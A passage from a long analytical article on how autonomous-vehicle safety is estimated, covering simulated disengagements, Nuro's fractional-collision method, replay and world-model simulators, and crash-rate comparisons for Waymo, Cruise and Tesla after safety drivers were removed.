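Waymo's result also depends on the many takeovers that, according to its simulations, prevented no contact. The simulations added 27 contacts from disengagements to the record. Since fewer than one disengagement in 1,000 ended in simulated contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. If the simulator missed a contact in one of every 1,000 disengagements, it missed about 27 contacts, or half of those that would have happened without the takeovers. The problem would be milder for a set that contains only safety takeovers, such as the 69 in Google's first disengagement report, of which 13 ended in simulated contact.

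### Fractional collisions

Waymo's models give one response to each situation, but real people's responses vary. A driver who is adjusting the radio, for example, may not brake in time when another driver would. Schwall and colleagues chose single responses for transparency and simplicity, and suggested probabilistic responses as a possible improvement.

At the self-driving company Nuro, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, developed a method of this kind. For each conflict between two road users, they identify who started it and who has to respond. They then find the point of reaction, the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the danger. From there they simulate many possible responses, each with a probability based on human data. The main thing that varies is the reaction time, though the model also varies how hard people brake. The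 probability of a collision of severity L is

P(L) = Σ p(r), summed over all responses r that end in severity L.

A conflict with a 20 percent chance of an injury collision counts as 0.2 injury collisions. Adding these fractions over all conflicts gives the expected number of injury collisions.

Nuro classifies the severity of a collision between two vehicles by how much the impact changes a vehicle's speed. A change of less than 6 mph counts as property damage, 6 to 20 mph as an injury, and more than 20 mph as a more serious injury.

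A simplified case shows how a reaction time becomes a severity. Suppose an automated car has stopped in its lane for no good reason, and another car is approaching at v = 15 m/s (34 mph). The approaching driver is d = 30 metres away at the point of reaction and can brake at b = 7 m/s². If the driver reacts after r seconds, the speed u at impact follows from

u² = v² − 2b(d − vr).

If the right side is zero or less, the driver stops in time, which happens for any reaction time up to 0.93 seconds. A driver who takes between 0.93 and 1.07 seconds hits the stopped car at less than 12 mph. If the cars weigh the same and move together after impact, each car's speed changes by half the impact speed, or less than 6 mph, so the collision counts as property damage. Any slower reaction leads to an injury collision.

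Suppose 75 percent of drivers would react within 0.93 seconds, 10 percent between 0.93 and 1.07 seconds, and 15 percent later. The conflict then counts as 0.10 property-damage collisions and 0.15 injury collisions. A model with one fixed reaction time would count no collision if that time were 0.9 seconds and a whole injury collision if it were 1.1 seconds.

In one of Nuro's simulated cases, the automated car turned right into a road where traffic had been waiting for a school bus, and stopped unnecessarily after entering the lane. The model estimated a 91.5 percent chance of no collision and an 8.5 percent chance of an injury collision. In another case, a cyclist crossed the stop line at an intersection in front of a car. The model estimated a 50 percent chance of no collision, 30 percent of property damage and 20 percent of injury.

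### Nuro's validation

Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on events involving ordinary drivers, where the outcome was known. Some events came from SHRP2, a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and others from Nexar, a dashcam company. For comparison, they calculated how many collisions would have happened if the responding drivers had not braked at all.

| Events | Actual collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions if nobody braked |
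|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, 17 collisions | 17 | 12.60 | 17 |
| SHRP2, 65 near-collisions | 0 | 4.56 | 17 |
| SHRP2, all 82 | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Nexar, all 168 | 131 | 78.74 | 141 |

The SHRP2 total is within 1 percent of the actual number of collisions, but only because two errors cancel. The method predicted too few collisions in the events that ended in one and too many in the events that didn't. Some of this is intended, because an event that ended in a collision may have involved a driver who was unusually slow to react, and most other drivers would have avoided the collision. Over a representative sample, such differences should balance out.

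The sample's mix of events therefore matters a great deal. Roy-Singh and colleagues selected roughly one collision for every four near-collisions, but they had found 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions in the SHRP2 data, or about one for every fifteen. If the selected events were typical of each kind, the method would predict about 59 collisions for the full set, compared with the 33 they found. They chose events to represent the range of drivers, so the selected near-collisions may not be typical, but the close match is still much weaker evidence than it seems.

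In the Nexar test, by contrast, the method predicted 40 percent too few collisions, and assuming that nobody braked gave a more accurate estimate. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the large share of collisions in that set. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that neither test shows how accurate the method is for an ordinary mix of driving.

The method predicted the severity of collisions less accurately than their total number. For the SHRP2 events, it predicted 14 collisions in the two injury classes, when 10 occurred, and about 3 property-damage collisions, when 7 occurred.

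Nuro then used sensor data from 250,000 miles of its own test driving to simulate how a newer software release would have driven them. The software started six conflicts with other vehicles that had some chance of ending in a collision. Adding up those chances gave an expected 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 property-damage collisions, or about one collision every 120,000 miles. A count of whole collisions might well have been zero, so adding up the chances makes better use of limited mileage. But the estimate comes from only six conflicts, and their risk may be inflated because the replayed vehicles could not respond realistically to the new software. Nuro accepted this because it mainly wanted to find faults to fix.

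The company also found 376 conflicts that other road users started. In 13 of them, the modelled human drivers did better than Nuro's software. In one, another vehicle cut in beside the simulated car, which moved over and slowed down but still had a minor collision. By the model's estimate, 56 percent of human drivers would have avoided the collision.

### Traffic that cannot react

Replaying recorded traffic takes little compute and preserves what people really did. But once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the other vehicles keep moving as if it were still on that path.

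In *AETHER* (November 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how much this affects collision counts. They rebuilt 55 real street scenes in a simulator and had four publicly available driving programs drive through them for up to 12 seconds at a time. They did each run twice from the same starting point, once with the other vehicles following their recorded paths and speeds exactly, and once with those vehicles following their recorded paths but braking if something was in the way.

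| Runs with a collision, out of 656 pairs | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Car under test not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Car under test at fault | 113 | 139 |

Reactive traffic eliminated nearly all the collisions that the tested car did not cause. Under replay, 98 percent of these were rear-end collisions, typically because the tested car drove more slowly than the original and the recorded vehicle behind it did not slow down. Only 6 percent followed hard braking by the tested car, so careless driving can't explain many of them. This is the problem with the following car in Waymo's example, and it more than doubled the number of collisions.

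The abstract also concludes that replay undercounts the collisions the tested car causes, but the evidence for this is weak. The count rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic, a difference of 4 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 10, so the rise could be due to chance. The reactive version also adds vehicles where traffic is thin, which gives the tested car more to hit.

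Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. The simulated vehicles don't change lanes and use a standard formula to keep a safe distance, so they are probably more reliable than human drivers. Waymo's study includes 14 real collisions in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car. A simulator in which following drivers almost always brake in time would miss many such collisions, while pure replay would produce rear-end collisions that would not have happened.

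### What the software sees off the recorded path

The simulation also needs camera images from the simulated car's position. If an operator kept a steady speed where the software would have braked at 3 m/s², the simulated car is 6 metres behind the real one after two seconds. The cameras recorded the street from the real car's position, so the simulator has to construct the view from 6 metres further back.

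Li and colleagues measured how well a driving program called UniAD detected vehicles and pedestrians in such simulated images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.38 with real images, about 0.27 with simulated images from the recorded path, and 0.24 with simulated images from three metres to the side of the path. Most of the drop therefore came from switching from real to simulated images, and a smaller part came from leaving the path.

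Their simulator marks each moment of a run as trusted or untrusted, depending on how far the car has moved sideways or turned away from its recorded path. With reactive traffic, 64 percent of the at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments. For the other 36 percent, the researchers could not tell whether the driving program or the images were to blame. The trust threshold is based on a comparison with detection in simulated images from the recorded path, not in real ones, so even trusted moments have limits.

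*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly images can affect the outcome. The researchers tested one driving program in nine simulated scenes with one other car, which cut in front, approached head-on or stood still facing the tested car. They changed only the other car's appearance and kept its controls the same. Only 12 of 54 runs ended without a collision when they rebuilt the other car from the views in the original recording, which often left its unseen sides distorted or missing. That number rose to 34 when they used a complete 3D model instead.

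Both simulators ran the same driving program, so an analyst who used the first would have blamed the program for many collisions that distorted images helped cause. Even with the better images, the figure of 34 may be wrong, because no real car drove these scenes.

Errors in simulated images can make a takeover look more or less necessary than it was. A distorted pedestrian might go undetected, causing a simulated collision that wouldn't have happened on the road. A simulator could also show a pedestrian more clearly than the real camera did at night, hiding the fault that made the operator take over. Waymo reduced this risk by using the recorded sensor data and simulating only a few seconds, during which the car usually can't move far from its real path.

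### World models that forget what happened

Some newer simulators generate the whole scene with a world model, a neural network trained on driving video to predict what the camera will record next if the car follows a given path. Other vehicles in the generated video can react to the car, which seems to solve the problem with replay. Developers have promoted these models as a way to explore what would have happened if a car had acted differently.

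Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual way of using them answers a different question. Call the video before the change of action H, the new action a′, and the video of what really followed F. A world model normally predicts the future Y from

p(Y | H, a′),

which describes what tends to happen after such a history if the car does a′. The counterfactual question is about one particular event, so the prediction should also use what is known about how that event continued:

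p(Yₐ′ | H, F).

Suppose a car emerges from a side street just after an operator takes over. The recording shows the car, but a world model given only the video from before the takeover may generate a realistic street where no car appears. The takeover will then look unnecessary.

To measure this, the researchers needed the true outcome of the action the car didn't take, which real driving never provides. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to run the same scripted event twice with different actions by the car, and also ran a version without the event. In each of 186 cases, they scored how closely a world model's video resembled the true outcome compared with the version without the event. A score of 1 means the video matches the true outcome, 0 means the event is missing entirely, and 0.5 means the video is equally similar to both.

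Two publicly available world models from 2024, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Their videos were closer to a world where the event never happened. When Zhang and colleagues also supplied the camera footage from after the change of action, shifted to the new viewpoint, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. They did not retrain either model, so the improvement came from the added evidence and how they combined it with the generated video.

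The test covered only one second of driving, and the other vehicles followed scripts and could not react. The score measures whether the right event appears in the images, not whether the cars would have collided. Newer models may do better, but no model has information about a car that appears only in video it has not received.

Takeovers make this harder because the recording afterwards can mix events that the simulation should keep with reactions to the operator. For example, it may show a pedestrian stepping off the curb, then stepping back because the operator braked. A good simulation has to keep the step off the curb but reconsider the step back. Pure replay keeps both, while a world model given only the video from before the takeover may omit them. Waymo's procedure is meant to separate the two by keeping the recorded behaviour until it conflicts with the simulated car's path.

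### Short horizons

Waymo simulated only the few seconds after a disengagement because human behaviour becomes much harder to predict beyond that. A simulation this short works well when a car is about to hit something, but it can miss mistakes that take longer to cause harm. If a car enters the wrong lane on an empty road, for example, and the simulation ends before anyone else arrives, the mistake counts as harmless.

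Waymo also estimated severity from the first impact alone, although a car can be pushed into another lane and hit again. This probably matters less, because the first impact was at least as severe as any later one in 99 percent of police-reported crashes between vehicles on comparable roads, and in 95 percent of the fatal ones.

### Who controls the simulator

The company running the simulation chooses how to model other people's behaviour, and that choice can determine the result. In one of Waymo's eight airbag-level events, another vehicle drove the wrong way toward the Waymo car late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a full stop. Waymo judged that the other driver was probably impaired or very tired and would not have swerved, so the simulation ended with a 29 mph impact. An alert driver might have avoided the collision. Waymo's assumption made its record look worse, but because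 its behaviour models are proprietary, outsiders have to trust that it was equally strict in the thousands of cases it cleared.

World models can let users make this choice with a text prompt. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes a description of how other road users behave. It was tested in situations where the simulated car forced its way in front of another vehicle. With replayed traffic, every test ended in a collision. The collision rate was 87.5 percent with the Vista model and 18 percent with the CausalDrive model when the description was "Polite". The CausalDrive model can also generate aggressive drivers who refuse to give way.

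This is useful for training software on varied situations, which is one of its purposes, but it lets an analyst who is judging a takeover choose the answer. Yan and colleagues count every collision in this test as false, so fewer collisions always look better. But some real drivers fail to brake when a car forces its way in, and the test has no real outcomes to show whether 18 percent is too high or too low.

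A company can reduce this freedom by fixing its models before it looks at the takeovers and by reporting results under several assumptions. It should tell readers, for example, if a simulated contact disappears when the other driver reacts 0.2 seconds faster. Outside analysts would still need the logs and the models to check whether the company had followed its own rules.

### Validation without the true outcome

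A takeover prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it, so developers cannot check the simulated outcome against a real one. They can only test the simulator on events with known outcomes and then argue that takeovers are similar enough to those events.

The easiest way to test the simulation is to run it on events that nobody interrupted. An engineer cuts the recording just before a tense moment, simulates the rest and compares the result with what really happened. A large fleet has thousands of such events, but they are probably milder than the ones in which operators stepped in. The same difference makes it hard to estimate interrupted trials from completed ones. Roy-Singh and colleagues decided against validating their method on Nuro's own driving because the company's safety drivers react faster than average and disengagements cut off the most important part of the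 event. Collisions and near-collisions of ordinary drivers supply some of the missing data, but they involve human errors rather than software errors.

To test whether a simulator can remove the effects of an operator's action, engineers need the same event with and without a takeover, which hidden endings don't provide. They can stage the event on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian, once with an operator who brakes and once with nobody intervening. They then give the simulator only the recording with the takeover and check whether it predicts the other run. The track test uses real sensors, brakes and software, but a dummy can't react to the car as a person would. CARLA allows many more pairs, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, but its people are also artificial, and so are its images.

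The results should list missed collisions and false collisions separately, because the two can cancel out and leave the total correct, as they did in Nuro's SHRP2 test. They should also compare predicted and actual severity. If a method gives probabilities, about one in five of the events with a predicted 20 percent chance of collision should end in a collision. Checking this takes many events, because even with 100 of them, anything from 12 to 28 collisions would be consistent with the prediction.

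Showing that a simulator rarely clears a dangerous takeover requires even more data. To be 95 percent confident that it is wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases it clears, a developer would need about 3,000 cleared events with known outcomes and no errors. Even then, the simulator could still miss up to about 27 contacts in Waymo's 2019 data.

Once a company removes the operators, it can also check the crash rate it estimated from actual and simulated events. Waymo counted 7 actual and simulated airbag-level events in 6.1 million supervised miles, or about 1.1 per million miles. At that rate, the study's 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about 0.07 such events. They produced one, when another car hit a Waymo vehicle from behind. The chance of at least one was about 7 percent, so the crash is only slight evidence that the simulations were too optimistic. A proper test would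 need millions of driverless miles on the same roads with the same software, but Waymo kept changing its software.

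## What driverless operation showed about failures that drivers had caught

When a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can stop a failure before it becomes a crash. If drivers had been preventing many crashes, the crash rate should rise once they are gone. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they can compare two conditions they did not set up.

In a proper experiment, a company would remove the drivers from a random half of its cars and change nothing else. In practice, several other things change when a company removes the drivers.

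| What else changes | Likely effect on the driverless crash rate |
|---|---|
| The software is newer | Lower |
| Companies remove drivers only from systems they consider ready | Lower |
| Companies choose where and when to start | Usually lower |
| No driver can cause a crash by taking over badly | Lower |
| Driverless crashes may fall under stricter reporting rules | Higher |

Most of these differences lower the driverless rate, so even if the rate stays flat after the drivers leave, the drivers may have been preventing many crashes with the earlier software. A large rise is stronger evidence that they were, unless stricter reporting explains it.

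### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared supervised cars, driverless cars and Uber drivers on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. The table adds 95 percent confidence intervals, which account only for random variation in the number of crashes.

| Driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
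|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 14.9–16.2 |
| Supervised automated cars, December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13.3–18.5 |
| Waymo, driverless, September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 7.7–23.6 |
| Cruise, driverless without fares, March 2022 to August 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 38.6–85.2 |
| Cruise, driverless with fares, June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 37.2–102.3 |

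Waymo's driverless crash rate was slightly below the supervised rate, but with only 14 crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times the supervised rate. That still rules out a very large rise. Waymo's 2020 simulations implied that its cars around Phoenix would have had 2.35 times as many contacts without their drivers. The same factor in San Francisco would have given about 37 crashes per million miles, well above the range for Waymo's driverless rate. This suggests that by 2022 Waymo's software depended less on its drivers. It doesn't show that the simulations were wrong, because they tested 2019 software in a different city.

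Cruise's two driverless programmes together crashed almost four times as often as the supervised cars (interval 2.7 to 5.4), a gap too large for chance to explain. We would expect such a gap if Cruise's drivers had been catching many failures. But the supervised figure pools Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, and Cruise's cars may have crashed more often than the others even with drivers aboard. Without a separate supervised rate for Cruise, nobody can say how much its crash rate rose without them.

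Reporting differences probably explain part of the gap. Chen and Shladover took the supervised crashes from reports to California's DMV and most of the driverless ones from federal reports, which at the time covered any contact. Injuries occurred in 23 of the 145 supervised crashes but in only 2 of Cruise's 44 driverless ones. The supervised cars had 2.5 injury crashes per million miles and Cruise had 2.8, which is nearly the same, although a rate based on two crashes is very uncertain. Cruise's higher overall crash rate therefore came almost entirely from crashes without a reported injury.

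Looser reporting can't explain why Cruise did so much worse than Waymo, however, since both companies filed under the same federal order. If Cruise had just reported more scrapes, its reported crashes should have been milder than Waymo's, but they were more serious. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, judged that 37 percent of the reported crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars were bad enough that a reasonable person might have told the police, compared with 17 percent for Waymo's.

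The hours of operation also differed, and researchers disagree about whether this helped or hindered the driverless cars. At first, driverless cars in San Francisco drove mostly at night. Chen and Shladover think this helped the cars because they met fewer people and less traffic, but Waymo's researchers have found that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

The human crash rate is also uncertain. Cruise used a study that estimated that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crash once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. Cruise's driverless cars would look about average against that benchmark. Chen and Shladover suspect that the study counted some crashes twice. They also think their own Uber figure may be too low, because drivers may not report every crash.

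In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the driver had disengaged the system just before impact, so the takeover came too late or did not help.

Chen and Shladover conclude that the samples are too small to show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. That is true of Waymo's first million miles, but by August 2023 Cruise's numbers were large enough to justify asking why its cars were hitting things so often.

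### Waymo's record after 271 million miles

Waymo has since driven enough miles without drivers to replace guesses with fairly precise rates. It counts 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways.

| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes, approximately | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
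|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

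The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Without it, the human injury rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues read the federal report of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (interval 60 to 75 percent).

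Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had driven very little there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weaker result in San Francisco.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure is for the dense districts where its cars drive and is corrected for unreported crashes, while the IIHS figure is for a wider urban area and has no such correction. Teoh and colleagues also screened out minor Waymo crashes, which lowers their rate for Waymo too. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90 percent below the human rate by its own method and 76 percent below by theirs.

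Empty cars exaggerate the advantage of driverless cars over human drivers in injury crashes. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across several companies. Among comparable crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer because empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag deployments.

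Jang's study and the IIHS study both rely partly on the companies' own crash descriptions. Jang had a language model work out from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other. The recorded damage showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same descriptions.

Streetsblog USA also objects to the standard itself, calling the safety bar set by human drivers "way too low". The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a system safe. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh nevertheless says it is fair to say that Waymo's cars crash less than humans in the areas where they operate.

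Waymo's driverless record can be compared with the actual and simulated crashes from its supervised testing. Around Phoenix in 2019, there were seven actual and simulated airbag-level crashes in 6.1 million supervised miles, or about 1.1 per million. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered 92 million miles in Phoenix, with 0.30 airbag-level crashes per million. The rate of crossing and turning collisions, which drivers seemed to be preventing most, fell even further, from five in the 6.1 million supervised miles to 12 in 271 million driverless miles across all cities. Either the software improved a great deal or the simulations were too pessimistic. Nobody ran the 2019 software without drivers for long enough to find out which, though Waymo had seven years to work on the faults that its drivers and simulations had exposed.

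### How far a good crash record reaches

Waymo's driverless miles largely remove the censoring problem for crashes. When a car with no driver heads for another vehicle, nobody aboard ends the episode early, so the car either avoids the collision or crashes, and Waymo must report the result. An analyst no longer needs to know how nervous the drivers were or what share of their takeovers was necessary.

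That answer applies only to the system that produced the record. Cruise ran driverless cars in the same city as Waymo, partly during the same months, and its crash rate was about four times as high. Both companies had completed supervised testing and obtained state permits, so a third company's supervised record would not show whether its driverless crash rate would be closer to Waymo's or Cruise's.

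The results also apply only to the roads and software used in the comparison. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. It pools every software release since driverless service began, but mostly reflects recent versions because over 80 percent of the miles date from after 2024. A new release could still introduce a fault that would not show in the average for months. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare rates of fatal crashes alone.

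Finally, these are rates of crashes, not failures. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. If a car stops in the wrong place and blocks an ambulance, but nothing hits it, the comparison leaves out the failure and still counts the car's miles.

### Failures that leave no crash

Safety drivers used to resolve this second kind of failure without anyone noticing. If a supervised car stopped in an intersection and could not determine how to proceed, the driver took the wheel and drove on. The log showed a takeover in slow traffic with no danger of collision, which an analyst would reasonably have classed as routine. A simulation would also have shown little danger, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. Without a safety driver, the same failure left the car in the road until it recovered or someone came to move it.

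Some of these failures appeared early at emergency scenes. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief told state regulators that driverless cars had interfered with fire crews more than 50 times that year. Firefighters reported cars that stopped in front of stations, drove into active scenes or ran over hoses. A safety driver would have seen the flashing lights and steered around the scene, probably without thinking of it as preventing a failure.

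Signal outages cause many such failures at once. The 1,593 prolonged stops during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 happened because many cars reached dark traffic lights on the same evening. A supervised test could have included a dark signal, and the driver might have waved the car through or taken over. But testing one car at a time could hardly have shown what happens when hundreds request help at once.

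Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct the software. These passes are dangerous because a child crossing in front of a bus relies on traffic to stop. But an illegal pass usually hits nobody, so it doesn't appear in crash rates, and a simulation that checks only for contact wouldn't detect it. A safety driver who braked for the bus's stop sign would have prevented the violation but also hidden the fault.

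Some failures did involve contact, but they reveal little about driving in ordinary traffic. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that caused crashes, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The cars had been hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. An attentive driver sees a chain across an entrance well before the car reaches it, so supervised testing could easily have recorded these failures as early, precautionary takeovers.

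A company can also censor failures by suspending service. Claims Journal reports that Waymo did this in Atlanta after its cars couldn't handle floods. Suspending service is sensible, but like Uber's instruction to disengage before right turns across bike lanes, it keeps the software out of situations it can't handle, so no failures are recorded there. Any failure rate that Waymo publishes for Atlanta therefore covers only the weather in which it chose to operate.

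These counts show that safety drivers had been hiding these faults, but not how often, and they can't be turned into failure rates as easily as crash counts can. No agency has published how many school buses Waymo's cars passed correctly or how many fire scenes they avoided. Human drivers also sometimes block fire engines, and nobody keeps a comparable count for them.

### Cruise's collision of October 2023

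The most serious example happened about a month after Chen and Shladover's data ended. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped.

A human driver would have kept the car stopped, but the Cruise car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response to that was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

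The first failure was a collision that many human drivers could not have avoided, since the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. Supervised testing and simulation can both provide evidence about such collisions. The second failure was the decision to move after the crash. Supervised testing had almost no chance of revealing it, because when a test car hits something, its safety driver keeps it where it is or takes control. In each of the 145 supervised crashes in Chen and Shladover's data, the software might have done the wrong thing next, but a driver was aboard to prevent it.

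Censoring is most complete after a collision. Drivers let some near-misses play out, but they all intervene once the vehicle has hit something, so there is almost no data on what it would do next by itself. Only a deliberate test with a dummy on a closed track would have provided that data.

A crash rate would not have revealed the fault either, because it doesn't measure severity. The event counts as one crash whether the car stayed still or dragged the woman down the street.

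Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide within days, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for the omission. Nobody was aboard to cut the event short, but the outcome still reached regulators late because the company chose what to report.

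The recall addressed a fault that a single event had exposed. It could not show how many other rare situations Cruise's safety drivers had always handled, and because Cruise never rebuilt its driverless service, that number remains unknown.

### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is the most recent case, and it removed its safety monitors unusually quickly. It began in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began offering rides without these monitors in what its head of AI called "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that an outside tracker never counted more than eight such cars in the early months, and that at least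 four of those later went unseen for 30 days. By June 2026 the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors.

In July, Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September the total had passed one million miles across Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but Tesla gave no breakdown by city (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry monitors because California requires them.

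Federal crash reports allow a rough comparison. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles for the period with monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a persistent critic of Tesla, counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles for the period without them, through September.

| | With monitors, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Without monitors, January to September 2026 |
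|---|---|---|
| Miles | about 800,000 | nearly 2 million |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Crashes per million miles | 17.5 | 12 |
| 95% interval | 9.6–29.4 | 7.7–17.9 |

The crash rate may have fallen by a third after the monitors left, but the numbers are also consistent with no change or a modest increase. Unlike the San Francisco comparison, this one involves a single company under one version of the federal reporting order. The mileage figures are less reliable, since the first is an outside estimate and the second comes from Tesla. The software was also newer in the second period, and Tesla started with a handful of cars. The comparison therefore can't show that the monitors had been doing nothing. It also leaves open how many crashes they prevented, which Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* described as "an unknown number".

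Going by Tesla's own mileage, the crash rate of its driverless robotaxis roughly halved after July, though with so few crashes the drop could be chance. The robotaxis had 9 crashes in more than 400,000 miles through July, and 15 in about 1.5 million miles in August and September. Motorhead cites the rise from 3 crashes a month between May and July to 9 in August and 6 in September as evidence that the robotaxis have become less safe, but those counts don't adjust for the extra miles driven.

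Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is no better supported, because it depends on what "notable" means. Most of the 9 driverless crashes through July must have happened before or around the time of the announcement. The software plainly didn't cause some of them. In both incidents reported for mid-June to mid-July, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). A company can fairly point that out, but it then needs to publish its rule for excluding incidents.

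Official severity labels need the same care. Federal data list one September crash in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care. The failure may be real, since a driver might have slowed down for the pothole, but most people would picture something worse from the label.

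In September Tesla also began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car built without a steering wheel or pedals. It was involved in eight crashes in about two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Without the Cybercab's own mileage, that number can't be meaningfully compared with other crash counts. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the car meets federal safety standards, which is separate from how well it drives.

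### The people who still intervene

Remote assistance censors failures in driverless cars just as a safety driver's takeover does, because a person can still intervene when the car's software has low confidence in how to proceed. If a Waymo car stops behind a double-parked truck and a remote worker confirms that it may go around, the car continues its trip and the record shows an ordinary ride. Nobody will know whether, without that answer, the car would have waited for ten minutes, found its own way around or made a mistake.

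Remote staff censor different failures than safety drivers do. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that a signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and its remote staff in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. At 30 mph, a car covers nearly 7 metres while a signal goes overseas and back, before the worker can react. Remote staff therefore can't save a car that is about to hit someone, but they can help one that has stopped or is moving slowly. As a result, Waymo's crash rates are close to what the software would produce alone, but its stalls are probably much rarer than they would be without help.

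This distinction has exceptions. A remote worker who steers a car away from a closed street may prevent a collision that would have happened a minute later. Remote help can also cause a failure. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car wrong information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo had said that its software can reject suggestions from remote staff, but it did not reject this one.

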